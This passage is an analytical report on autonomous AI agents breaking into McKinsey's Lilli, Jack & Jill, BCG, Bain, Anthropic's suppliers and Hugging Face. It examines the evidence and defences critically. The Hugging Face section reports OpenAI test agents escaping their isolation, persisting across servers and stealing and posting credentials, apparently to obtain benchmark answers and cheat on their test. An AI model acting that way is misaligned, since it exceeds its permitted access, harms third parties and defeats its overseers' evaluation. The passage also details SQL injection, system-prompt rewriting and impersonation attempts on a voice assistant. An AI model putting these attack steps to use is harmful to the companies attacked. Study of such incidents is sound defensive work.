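| Custom AI assistants and shared workspaces | 384,000 and 94,000 | Reachable. |
| Files and agent messages passing through outside AI services | 1.1 million and 217,000 | Reachable. |

CodeWall does not claim to have copied any of this in bulk. It says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws, determine their scope and document them. But the agent worked from outside McKinsey, so any data it read had left the company's systems. A small amount of exfiltration in the strict sense is therefore likely, even if CodeWall later deleted everything.

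CodeWall has not published proof of these figures. Kiledjian points out that it released no screenshots, no requests that others could examine and no hashes, which are short codes calculated from data that would let someone confirm later which data CodeWall had. Kiledjian also doubts that an agent could have gained full access in two hours, because blind SQL injection is slow. In this kind of attack, the application does not display the results of the attacker's command, so the attacker has to infer them, often by asking yes-or-no questions. At seven questions per character, extracting a 200-character message takes 1,400 requests, and extracting 46.5 million such messages would take about 65 billion.

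Counting messages is much easier than copying them. If an attacker halves the range of possible answers with each question, 26 yes-or-no questions are enough to find any whole number below 67 million. The agent could therefore have learned the exact number of messages while reading very few of them. The error messages in CodeWall's attack probably revealed more than a yes or no each time, and the fifteen attempts only got the agent to its first real data. Two hours is a believable time for finding the flaw, counting the rows in each table and reading samples, but a much less believable time for copying everything through a blind injection.

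CodeWall's message count is roughly consistent with Lilli's usage. At 500,000 prompts a month, staff would have sent at most 19 million prompts between the start of 2023 and February 2026, or 38 million messages counting one reply to each. CodeWall's total is somewhat higher, but 500,000 is a minimum, and the table may also have stored other kinds of message. CodeWall describes the 57,000 accounts as every employee on the platform, yet McKinsey has about 43,000 employees. The extra accounts may belong to former employees.

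CodeWall says the database gave a direct download address for each file. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". Both could be right if the storage system required its own login, because the addresses alone would not then have given access to the files. CodeWall does not report opening a file, and Choda (2026), in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, concludes that CodeWall's evidence on files consists of names and download paths.

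McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) reports that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data or confidential client information. This finding is compatible with most of CodeWall's report, because system prompts and employee identifiers are not client data, and messages can be reachable without anyone having opened them. The two accounts would conflict more if the agent had read real conversations, since consultants discuss clients in them, but CodeWall does not say whether it did.

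The statement is reassuring only to the extent that the investigators could see who had read the data. Databases normally log changes so that they can recover from a crash, but many do not log every read unless the operator turns that on. If Lilli's database did not log reads, a lack of evidence would be a weak reason to think that nobody had read client data. McKinsey did not name the forensics firm or say which logs it examined. D'Angelo notes that McKinsey had already given the investigators' finding to the news site The Register on 9 March, only a week after the repair. Kiledjian considers the nine days between discovery and publication a short time to complete a forensic review, look for related flaws and rule out earlier intruders.

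Later accounts have dropped many of these qualifications. Milliman, a consulting firm, wrote that the agent extracted all 46.5 million messages and the credentials of 57,000 users, although CodeWall mentions accounts, not passwords. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* states that no client data were compromised, whereas McKinsey said only that there was "no evidence" of this. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes the exposure as alleged, but the only report it lists is CodeWall's own. The many publications that repeat the figures therefore add little independent support for them.

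### Why write access to the prompts mattered

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as its conversations. CodeWall says the injection would have let an attacker rewrite the prompts with a single command, though it does not report doing so.

If an intruder added a one-sentence instruction for the assistant to omit pending lawsuits from its assessments of takeover targets, every consultant who asked for an assessment would get a fluent answer with genuine citations and no mention of lawsuits. The consultants would have little reason to doubt it, because it would come from their employer's own tool and everything in it would be true.

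Altering the system prompt would give an attacker more control than an indirect prompt injection. The altered prompt would affect everyone who uses the chatbot, while an injection hidden in a document affects only the people whose questions retrieve that document. The model would also be more likely to follow the altered prompt, because it is trained to put the operator's instructions first, and an injection has to overcome that training. Defences that teach a model to ignore instructions in documents would not help, because the model would receive the attacker's text as the operator's instructions.

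According to CodeWall, an intruder with the same access could also have instructed Lilli to include confidential details in its answers, which staff might then paste into documents for clients, or removed the instructions that kept Lilli from disclosing internal data. D'Angelo adds that attackers can target more than the prompts, since changing the retrieval settings or the labels on stored documents alters what the model reads and therefore how it answers.

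In Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), Jon Iwry argues that companies should treat such access as a threat to their decisions as well as to their data. After a break-in, they would need to ask whether anyone had changed the assistant's behaviour and whether staff should recheck its earlier answers. That could be a huge job, because finding every recommendation that relied on a slightly altered answer would be harder than listing the files an intruder copied.

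The argument has limits. Anyone who can write to a company's database can do serious damage without AI, for example by changing figures in its accounts. Users might also notice if an altered prompt produced strange answers, so small changes would be the most useful to an attacker. CodeWall has not published proof that the agent could have changed the prompts. The flaw was in a command that saved searches. To rewrite a prompt through it, an attacker would normally need the software to accept a second command, and the application's database account would need permission to change the prompts. CodeWall could have checked both without altering anything, but its report does not describe doing so.

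Other AI platforms can face the same danger as Lilli. The security firm SRLabs describes a separate test in which exposed administrator credentials let its testers read every conversation on an AI platform and change the settings that controlled how the platform's agent behaved. They did this through an ordinary administration page, so the prompt layer can need protection even when the database has no injection flaw.

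### Whether a changed prompt would leave a trace

CodeWall says a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". This is true of some kinds of monitoring. Many companies watch for altered program files, unexpected processes and new code releases, but changing a database row involves none of these.

But such a change can leave traces elsewhere. Kiledjian argues that detection depends on whether the company audits its database, keeps earlier versions of its settings and looks for unusual activity. The database's record of changes would include the new prompt, at least until the system deleted old entries. A backup from the previous night would contain the old prompt for comparison. If the application logged the full input it sent to the model, the log would contain the altered text and the time of each use. The fifteen attempts that produced error messages might also have left entries in an error log.

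An intruder with write access might delete logs stored in the same database, but not copies on a separate system that the application's account could not reach. CodeWall's statement is therefore too absolute. CodeWall could fairly say that a company may have no alarm for this event and may not look at the evidence until someone notices odd answers. Nobody has published enough about McKinsey's monitoring to judge whether it would have caught the change.

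Changing a prompt can affect as many people as changing the program, so companies have good reason to control both equally strictly. Choda recommends giving each part of an application its own database account. If the account behind Lilli's search endpoint had lacked permission to write prompts, the injection would still have exposed whatever that account could read, but it could not have altered Lilli's advice. Choda and Iwry also recommend keeping a history of every version and monitoring for unauthorised edits. Another option is to store prompts with the program's code, so that each change goes through the same review as a new release. Bad prompts then take longer to correct, which is one reason developers put prompts in databases.

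### How autonomous the agent was

CodeWall says that no human was involved in the attack. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) reports that Price told The Register the whole operation was autonomous, from choosing the target to writing the final report. But Price's other statements indicate that people had a larger role. Price set the criteria and wrote the request that led to McKinsey's selection. CodeWall's report also says "we decided" to point the agent at Lilli, so a person approved the agent's suggestion. That person was almost certainly Price, since the Financial Times reports that CodeWall had no other employees.

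The claim is more plausible for the break-in itself. Agents had already done everything CodeWall describes in laboratory tests, where they found SQL injections and adjusted their attempts to the replies. CodeWall told the Financial Times that the agent also stopped by itself once it had found the problems. But CodeWall has not published a log of the run, only two short remarks from the agent's reasoning, "WOW!" on finding the first employee identifier and "This is devastating" on seeing the scale. These don't show whether a person suggested a step, restarted a failed run or checked the results along the way. CodeWall also does not name the model it used, so other researchers cannot repeat the test on a similar system.

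The two-hour figure may partly reflect how CodeWall sets up its tests. Price told Sowash in *Hacking Jack & Jill*, in an interview about a later break-in at a recruitment company, that CodeWall gives its agent a two-hour window. If the agent had the same limit at McKinsey, two hours was the length of the test, and the agent may have found the flaw much sooner. The Stack reports that the run used $20 worth of tokens, which excludes the cost of building the agent and of Price's time.

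In the Hacker News discussion, CodeWall's founder explained that a language model had written most of the report's factual content from the agent's findings, while Price wrote the introduction and the closing summary. A model's draft can blur the difference between rows that an agent counted and rows that it read, which is the difference most in dispute here. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the text before agreeing on a publication date, which makes a wholly invented figure less likely. That review doesn't confirm the numbers, because a company may prefer not to dispute them in detail while it is still investigating.

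CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic. Its report ends by inviting companies to become early customers, and Price told Sowash that such research is part of its marketing. CodeWall's *Research & News* (2026) lists similar reports on two other consultancies, BCG and Bain, within five weeks. This motive matters most for the claims that only CodeWall can check, such as the size of the exposure and how independently the agent acted. It matters less for the existence of the flaw, which McKinsey confirmed even though the news was embarrassing for a firm that advises others on AI.

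### Whether McKinsey had authorised the test

McKinsey has a disclosure policy on HackerOne, a website through which companies receive reports from outside security researchers. Price told The Stack that CodeWall considers the policy explicit authorisation to test within its guidelines. The agent had already accessed the database when CodeWall reported the flaw and, according to Price, asked McKinsey for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action.

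HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* leaves each company to publish which systems researchers may test and on what conditions. DHInsights says the break-in fell within McKinsey's programme, which it says covers designated systems, but does not show that Lilli was one of them. Kiledjian also found no confirmation that Lilli was covered, and argues that a disclosure policy is not general permission to explore a production database. Even if Lilli was covered, a researcher could arguably have stopped after proving that the injection worked, without counting the rows in many tables.

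McKinsey appears to have accepted the report in good faith. It called Price a security researcher, fixed the flaws and cooperated on the publication. However, its statement refers to "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party", and the word "other" implies that McKinsey did not consider CodeWall authorised. The wording may be careless, but it is the closest the statement comes to addressing whether CodeWall had authorisation. If an agent picks targets by looking for disclosure policies, a person needs to read each policy before the agent starts, because the policy may not permit what the agent plans to do.

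### Which parts were specific to AI

The agent got in through weaknesses unrelated to language models: public documentation, missing login checks, SQL injection and broken object-level authorisation. These would have been just as dangerous in a payroll system. None of the steps CodeWall describes required the agent to chat with Lilli or mislead its model. In a Hacker News comment on CodeWall's report, Simon Willison called the attack a run-of-the-mill SQL injection and was disappointed that it was not a prompt injection against a well-known company.

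AI affected what an intruder could gain. Staff used Lilli for many kinds of work, so one database held conversations from across the firm. It also held the prompts that shaped Lilli's answers. A similar flaw in an ordinary document archive could have exposed or corrupted the documents, but it would not have let an intruder rewrite the instructions of a chatbot that most of the firm used.

The agent's contribution to the discovery is harder to judge. A skilled human tester who saw field names in a database error would probably have recognised the clue, and McKinsey could have found the mistake by reviewing its code. An agent makes it cheaper to look for such mistakes, and the $20 spent on Lilli suggests that attacking a live target can cost as little as it does in laboratory tests.

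## Other break-ins demonstrated by security firms

CodeWall attacked at least three other companies in the weeks around the Lilli test: the recruitment startup Jack & Jill and two of McKinsey's main rivals, BCG and Bain. Most of what is known about these three attacks comes from CodeWall. In October 2026 another startup, Cathedral, reported that its agents had reached internal systems at Anthropic, and Anthropic publicly confirmed the break-in.

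### Jack & Jill

Jack & Jill runs a recruitment service with two voice assistants. Jack coaches job-seekers, and Jill helps companies hire. By March 2026, 49,000 job-seekers had spoken to Jack. Job-seekers sign up with an email address, while companies' staff must log in through Google or Microsoft. Price, CodeWall's founder, told Sowash that he came across the service while looking for work and later wondered whether it had security problems. He did not contact the company before the test.

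CodeWall's *AI vs AI* describes how the agent combined four flaws. The agent started with a tool for improving CVs, in which a job-seeker pastes a link to a job advertisement and the company's server fetches the page. The server would also fetch pages from the company's own internal services, which let the agent obtain the login service's settings and the developer documentation covering 220 endpoints.

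The settings showed that a test mode was still on. It let programmers log in during development with invented email addresses and a fixed code, and the service never checked that the address existed. The agent could therefore get an account under any email address, though only as a job-seeker. One endpoint in the documentation added users to the company whose domain matched the one in their email address. Another gave new company users administrator rights, and it accepted any logged-in user, including job-seekers.

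Together, the flaws would have let an outsider become an administrator of any company on the service, though each looks minor alone. Matching users to companies by email domain is harmless if every address is genuine, and a fake job-seeker's account is of little use to an attacker if the job-seeker and company sides of the service are kept separate.

The agent proved this on CodeWall's own company account, where it could read colleagues' names and the signed contract, edit job advertisements and use the company's AI assistant. CodeWall says the same steps would have worked on any client, including Anthropic, Stripe and Monzo. In the interview with Sowash, Price described wider access, including to applicants' details and conversations. The written report documents access only to CodeWall's account, so other clients' data is better described as reachable than as accessed.

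CodeWall says the agent did all this within an hour. Its timeline starts on 28 February and lists the takeover as confirmed on 5 March, so the hour may be running time spread over several days. Jack & Jill fixed the flaws within an hour of hearing about them. According to Price, it also read a draft of the report and asked for a few changes. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* notes that all the details come from CodeWall and that nobody had published an independent check.

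The agent also tried to mislead the model, Jack. The voice service gave out connection details without requiring a login, so the agent generated speech and joined a call. Over 28 rounds, it posed as an ordinary candidate, as a journalist and as Donald Trump, claiming to have bought the company and demanding all its data. It also asked Jack to complete a sentence about Jack's instructions. Jack made some odd mistakes, such as greeting the journalist as a favourite writer called Seb, but gave away nothing confidential.

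That is a good result for Jack & Jill, but 28 rounds are few. If every round had been an attack with a 10% chance of success, the assistant would still have withstood all 28 about one time in twenty. In fact, some rounds were only small talk or questions about what Jack could do. Price recalled that the agent ran the sessions in about four simultaneous batches, which would have left it few chances to learn from Jack's replies.

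### BCG

After the Lilli test, CodeWall asked its research agent which companies were likely to have the same problems. The agent suggested BCG, reasoning that rival consultancies were building similar products at a similar pace. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* says the agent began with only the company's name and found thousands of web addresses and services, most of them closed to outsiders. One address led to a portal for BCG's analytics and AI tools, whose public documentation listed 372 endpoints. Most required a login, but one accepted SQL commands and returned the results without one.

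This flaw was simpler than the one in Lilli, where the agent had to insert a command into an endpoint meant for saving searches. BCG's endpoint was designed to run commands, apparently for the firm's own analysts, but it didn't require a login.

CodeWall counted 3.17 trillion rows of data behind the endpoint. Most of the data it describes, including employment histories, salaries, purchase receipts and companies' spending on cloud computing, came from commercial suppliers. The number of rows is a poor measure of the harm because the same person can appear in many monthly snapshots. CodeWall's figures for individual categories add up to only about 236 billion rows, or 7% of the total, and its report does not explain the rest.

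BCG's own data were probably more sensitive than the employment records. CodeWall stresses that the employment records describe hundreds of millions of real people, but suppliers were already selling the records, so they were less secret than a client's files. BCG's data included employees' names and login times, senior partners' pay, and a list linking 399 people in its data-science division to their client projects. The account behind the endpoint could also change data, so an intruder could have altered figures that consultants rely on, though CodeWall does not report doing so.

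The agent found the endpoint on 12 March, and CodeWall notified BCG the same day. BCG fixed it on 14 March. The company commented on several drafts of the report but declined to give a statement, so the report contains only CodeWall's view of how sensitive the data were.

Language models had a small part in this system. CodeWall mentions a trial project that used one to classify about 26,000 companies, but it does not mention a chatbot. The case is therefore better evidence about the security of databases at firms investing in AI than about the security of AI assistants.

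### Bain's Pyxis

Pyxis is more like Lilli. Part of Bain's private equity practice uses it to assess companies, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*, and its chatbot helps users analyse billions of consumer purchases.

One of the JavaScript files that Pyxis sends to visitors' browsers, where visitors can open and read them, contained a working username and password. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* says the agent found the credentials within 18 minutes and logged in. CodeWall concedes that any scanner could have flagged the password.

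The dashboard showed nothing very sensitive, so the agent examined the endpoints behind it. One was vulnerable to SQL injection and returned query results in its error messages. The endpoint's database account could read and write in 11 databases. The 18 minutes cover only the login, and CodeWall does not say how long the rest took.

The databases held 159 billion rows of consumer purchases. CodeWall calls the data sanitised, with codes in place of customers' names, but it also included postcodes, income bands and order totals. Someone who already knows a few of a person's purchases can sometimes identify that person in such data.

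The 9,989 conversations with the chatbot were also sensitive because employees of Bain's clients, including food brands, had asked about their rivals' sales and lost customers. The questions alone could reveal what a company was worried about. CodeWall quotes three of the questions with the names blacked out, so it read at least some of the conversations. OODA Loop reports that CodeWall could view nearly 10,000 conversations, but that does not establish how many it opened.

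The software stored the chatbot's system prompt with the details of each conversation, where any logged-in user could retrieve it. The prompt was 18,621 characters long and described Bain's methods for writing reports and the structure of its databases. Jack had refused to reveal its instructions when the agent asked, but training Pyxis's model to refuse in the same way would not have protected the prompt, because the software returned it without involving the model.

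Changing the password might not have been enough to remove an earlier intruder. An activity log contained 36,869 login tokens, each valid for a year and stored next to the employee's email address. Another endpoint would have let an intruder create accounts in the directory that controls staff logins.

CodeWall started the test on 12 March and notified Bain on 17 March. Bain replaced the password the next day and had fixed everything by 19 March. CodeWall praises this response, but its report includes no statement from Bain about the data.

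### Anthropic's business software

Cathedral's agents entered through business software that Anthropic and many other companies get from outside suppliers for sales and administration, not by breaking into Claude. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post article about Cathedral's report, the agents needed less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral disclosed the flaws in early October but withheld the suppliers' names for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of flaws they were.

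Anthropic confirmed the access but played down its extent. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. These systems held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The agents did not obtain customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

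An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off the access the same day. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) also quotes the spokesperson as saying there was no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. The monitoring evidently helped to end the intrusion, but the agents had already reached salary information and internal messages.

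Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, and that it exaggerated the consequences for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. A complete log of the agents' actions would help settle the dispute over disclosure. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He considers software from outside suppliers a difficult problem for the whole industry, but thinks Anthropic could have handled it better.

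The 12 hours do not include earlier work. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's software before it turned to the suppliers. TechRadar says that human researchers made those attempts and that the agents then succeeded, which suggests that the agents outperformed the humans. Tangermann and Inc. Russia do not distinguish between the humans' work and the agents'. Even if TechRadar is right, the agents had a different target, and perhaps an easier one.

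Diario de Cuyo's *Ciberataque a Anthropic* mentions a similar break-in at OpenAI in July 2026. Researchers from the firm Hacktron AI reached internal systems through flaws in OpenAI's developer community site, and OpenAI paid them a reward. The newspaper does not say whether AI agents carried out the break-in.

### How the agents got in

| Target | Way in | Reported time | What the agents reached | Target's response |
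|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack & Jill | Four minor flaws, combined | Under an hour, though CodeWall confirmed the takeover five days after starting | Administrator rights on CodeWall's own account | Fixed within an hour of the report |
| BCG | Endpoint that ran SQL without a login | Within a day | 3.17 trillion rows, described as mostly licensed data, and some staff data | Fixed in two days; declined to comment |
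| Bain | Password in a public file, then SQL injection | 18 minutes to log in | 159 billion rows of purchases, 9,989 chatbot conversations and a system prompt | Fixed in two days |
| Anthropic | Flaws in suppliers' business software | Under 12 hours, after days of other attempts | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages | Cut off access the same day; disputes the significance and Cathedral's conduct |

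CodeWall did not get in by misleading a model in any of its cases, including Lilli, and the Anthropic break-in probably did not work that way either. Cathedral's report attributes the Anthropic break-in to weaknesses in ordinary enterprise software, and security researchers cited in TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* describe a lapse in basic security rather than a sophisticated AI attack. The only reported attempt to mislead a model, at Jack & Jill, failed.

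These cases don't show that prompt injection is the smaller danger. CodeWall's agent looks for public documentation, open endpoints and SQL flaws, and an intruder who already controls the database has little reason to try prompt injection. Researchers who did look for prompt injections found EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. If a company repairs its endpoints, the model may become the easiest way for an attacker to get in.

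The cases do suggest why large companies with capable security teams still have elementary flaws. Suppose one web address in a thousand has a serious flaw, and flaws occur independently. A company with 3,000 addresses then has at least one flaw with probability

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

An agent can check every address, while a person with two weeks for a test may check only the most promising ones. This thoroughness seems to have mattered more than ingenuity at BCG and Bain.

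### Missing failures and missing comparisons

In June 2026 CodeWall listed four successful break-ins on its website. It does not say how many other companies its agent attacked, so the agent's success rate can't be calculated. There is a similar gap in Cathedral's case, since news reports attribute the account of its failed direct attempts to Anthropic.

The choice of targets adds to this selection bias. CodeWall picked Jack & Jill partly because a fashionable startup seemed likely to have security problems, and BCG because it resembled a company the agent had already broken into. A success rate among such targets would be weak evidence about companies in general.

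CodeWall calls its results at the three consultancies "three for three". Success against a whole group is better evidence than three unrelated successes only if CodeWall committed in advance to publishing all three results, which it doesn't claim to have done. Three is also a small sample, and an agent that succeeds 37% of the time would succeed in all three tests about one time in twenty. CodeWall says the agent had learned from the earlier break-ins what to look for at Bain, but it also says the BCG and Bain tests started on the same day, which left little time to learn from BCG.

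Cathedral, like CodeWall, sells the kind of product it demonstrates. Investors value it at $1.4 billion, and it has security contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic also had a strong reason to call the damage limited, since news of the break-in came out only hours after it had filed to sell shares to the public, according to TRT Haber. The most credible statements are those that don't help the company making them, such as Anthropic's confirmation that Cathedral got in, or CodeWall's admissions that Jack resisted its agent and that a scanner could have found Bain's password.

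How much people helped the agents is mostly undocumented. *Jack & Jill went up the hill* (2026), first published by CIO.com, reports Price as saying that the agent's only instruction was to "hack this target" and that he didn't know it could speak until he saw it creating audio files. This is some evidence that the agent acted independently, but people can build many attack methods into an agent's harness before giving it a short instruction. CodeWall has not published a full log of this break-in or the one at McKinsey. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* likewise finds too little technical detail about Cathedral to tell what the agents did alone.

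None of the reports compares an agent with a skilled person working on the same system. Price told CIO.com that the agent is already better than the experienced testers on CodeWall's team, but he described no test. CodeWall reportedly had no employees besides Price, so it is unclear who those testers were. A fair comparison would give an agent and several professionals the same target and time limit, then count the real flaws and false alarms from each.

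Without a human tester for comparison, the best guide to the agent's skill is how hard each flaw was to find. A person who read BCG's public documentation and tried the endpoints would probably have found the open one. The Jack & Jill break-in is better evidence of skill, because the agent had to see that a forgotten test mode made a harmless-looking endpoint dangerous. CodeWall suggests that a human tester might have noted the test mode and the endpoint separately and moved on, but it didn't have a human test the system.

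## Intrusions reconstructed from victims' records

Security firms choose which of their agents' steps to publish, and they seldom publish the failures. A victim's records can contain both successful and failed steps. The most detailed records so far come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. AI agents broke into the company in July 2026. They came from an OpenAI test of its own models' hacking ability and got out when the test's isolation failed.

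Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. The company published a technical timeline on 27 July. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes long passages from that timeline, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises it in detail.

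### Two weaknesses in the processing of datasets

When a user uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, a program called the worker processes it on Hugging Face's servers. The uploader writes the configuration file that specifies where the worker should find the data, so an attacker can write one too.

The agents first tried to make the worker fetch a web address from which cloud servers obtain their credentials. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, reports that this failed because Hugging Face let datasets load only from permitted addresses. But those restrictions did not cover files on the worker's own machine. The agents then supplied a file in HDF5, a scientific data format that lets one file refer to data in another. It referred to the worker's own files, and the worker returned their contents as if they were part of the dataset. This gave the agents the worker's source code,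 access tokens and other secrets.

The other weakness let the agents run commands. The worker used templates, which are texts with gaps for software to fill in. They put program code in a gap, and the worker ran it. As with the field names in Lilli, the software treated a stranger's text as part of a command. The agents did not need to mislead a language model at either step.

### From one worker to several clusters

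According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first ran a command on a worker at 17:24 on 11 July. The worker ran in a container, which separates a program from the rest of its server, and the server belonged to a cluster, a group of servers that one system manages.

The summary by noze gives the next steps in UTC. At 19:53 the agents created a container with access to its server's whole disk, which gave them full control of that server. They spread to eleven servers, using programs that restarted themselves. At 21:23 they used a key they had found to connect a server to Hugging Face's private network. At 22:43 they used a single stolen credential to become administrators of several clusters. The credential belonged to a connector that the clusters shared, and a configuration error had given the connector's account far too many rights. If OpenAI's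 time is also in UTC, the agents went from their first command to control of several clusters in a little over five hours.

Much of this movement relied on stolen identities. The agents found the key Hugging Face's software uses to sign identity tokens, so they could produce valid tokens themselves. They also gained permission to change the company's source code. On 12 July they reached 181 devices through the private network.

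### What the agents read and copied

Hugging Face's account is more specific about exposure than CodeWall's reports, because the company could compare the agents' activity with its own logs.

| Data or system | What the published accounts support |
|---|---|
| Five datasets related to hacking tests | Accessed. OpenAI says agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. |
| Internal database behind the dataset service | Accessed but not changed. Network records rule out bulk copying. |
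| Records of users' searches on that service | Accessed, but only operational metadata. |
| Hugging Face's own credentials and settings | Exfiltrated, at least in part. |
| Source code and published software | The agents could change the code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. |
| Customers' other models, datasets and applications | Not affected, according to Hugging Face. |

The five datasets were the only customer content the agents accessed. In the passages skybrian quotes, Hugging Face says the datasets held solutions to two hacking benchmarks, ExploitGym and CyberGym. In the version Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to those benchmarks. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted the solutions so they could cheat on their test.

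The agents' aim was narrow, but the damage went beyond the customer data they read, because they also exposed stolen data publicly. The security firm HiddenLayer found two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data, and retrieved 510 of the 544 files it had catalogued there. According to its report, *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), the files included a working credential for Hugging Face's cloud account, a database credential with no expiry date, and a file with 55 sets of internal settings. The cloud credential remained valid for several hours after the agents posted it, so anyone who found the repositories that evening could have used it.

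### Detection and containment

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says this system flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. However, according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nothing combined them or gave them a high enough priority.

The timing probably made this worse. The agents moved through the clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face wrote on the following Thursday that it had detected them "earlier this week". The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

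On 13 July the security team cut the agents' network access. Hugging Face closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and revoked the stolen credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials OpenAI asked it to revoke on 20 July.

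### The forensic work

The agents had worked from a server outside both companies, and Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that server while stopping the attack. It matched these logs with its own records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into some 6,280 clusters of related activity.

Many commands were unreadable at first because the agents had split, scrambled and compressed them. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators eventually recovered. They found the rest after working out the agents' key.

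Hugging Face first tried commercial language models for this analysis. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell investigators from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company again. Hugging Face estimates that the models did in hours what would usually take days.

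SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises companies to test their chosen model on real attack data before a break-in and to keep an open-weight model available. A company that first discovers its model's filters during a break-in loses time when it needs to respond quickly.

### Reconciling the dates

Published durations range from a weekend to six days, mostly because they measure different things.

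| Reported duration | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A weekend | Movement between Hugging Face's clusters, mainly on 11 and 12 July |
| Two and a half days | Time inside Hugging Face's systems, from 11 to 13 July |
| Four and a half days | All recovered actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July |
| Six days | Direct attacks on Hugging Face, according to an outside review |

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research carried out the outside review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports the six days without giving dates. If they ended on 13 July, they began on 8 July, before the break-in, so the figure probably includes attempts from outside.

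Some accounts of the intrusions run to 19 July because the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

Reports also differ on when the companies first spoke. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, which relies on Reuters, dates the first contact to about 20 July. Willison says OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, after the public disclosure, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Both could be right if Reuters meant the first contact about an attack by OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

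The total of 17,600 actions should also be interpreted with care, because about 4,900 of them date from 9 and 10 July, when the agents were preparing elsewhere. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total.

### How the agents made decisions

The log shows the agents changing methods when something blocked them. They switched to local files after the worker rejected their web addresses. When Hugging Face's systems blocked direct outgoing traffic, the agents sent it through an application on the company's public platform. CodeWall's reports describe such changes only briefly.

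Most of the actions achieved nothing. HiddenLayer's files show agents guessing file names one after another when a single command would have listed them. They wrote the same login procedure at least three times and ran one attack against six copies of the same program within six minutes, with identical results. One agent stopped the program that was maintaining its access and started a new one.

HiddenLayer concluded that the attacker was highly capable but had little memory. It also suggested that several agents might have been working in parallel, and METR's later review strengthens that explanation. Hugging Face had described a single agent, but METR counted about 700 that attacked the company directly. Some of the apparent forgetfulness was therefore probably different agents repeating the same commands, which a victim's log may not distinguish from one agent repeating itself.

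The agents persisted despite this waste. The temporary environments where they ran code started empty each time, but the agents rebuilt their tools, restored their communications and returned to earlier leads. A human intruder would normally give up many of these attempts to save time. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the case estimated that a skilled human would have needed weeks. The estimate is informal, because nobody gave a human the same task.

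### Traces that defenders can use

The agents left more traces than a careful human would. Elastic lists several from the investigation, including commands repeated seconds after they had worked, skilled attacks followed by malformed commands, and searches that mentioned the benchmark. These traces help investigators recognise an agent, but they are poor grounds for blocking traffic automatically, because ordinary scripts also repeat commands and future agents may leave fewer traces.

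Elastic recommends watching for suspicious results instead. A program that processes datasets would not normally need to open a command line, collect passwords or request a list of every secret in a cluster. An alert for any of these works whether the intruder is a person or an agent. Elastic sells such alerts, but the reasoning does not depend on its product.

Lists of suspicious web addresses would have helped less, because the agents communicated through public file-sharing sites, services that record web requests, and datasets on Hugging Face itself, rather than through servers of their own. Many companies allow traffic to such sites because staff use them for legitimate work.

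### How strong the evidence of autonomy is

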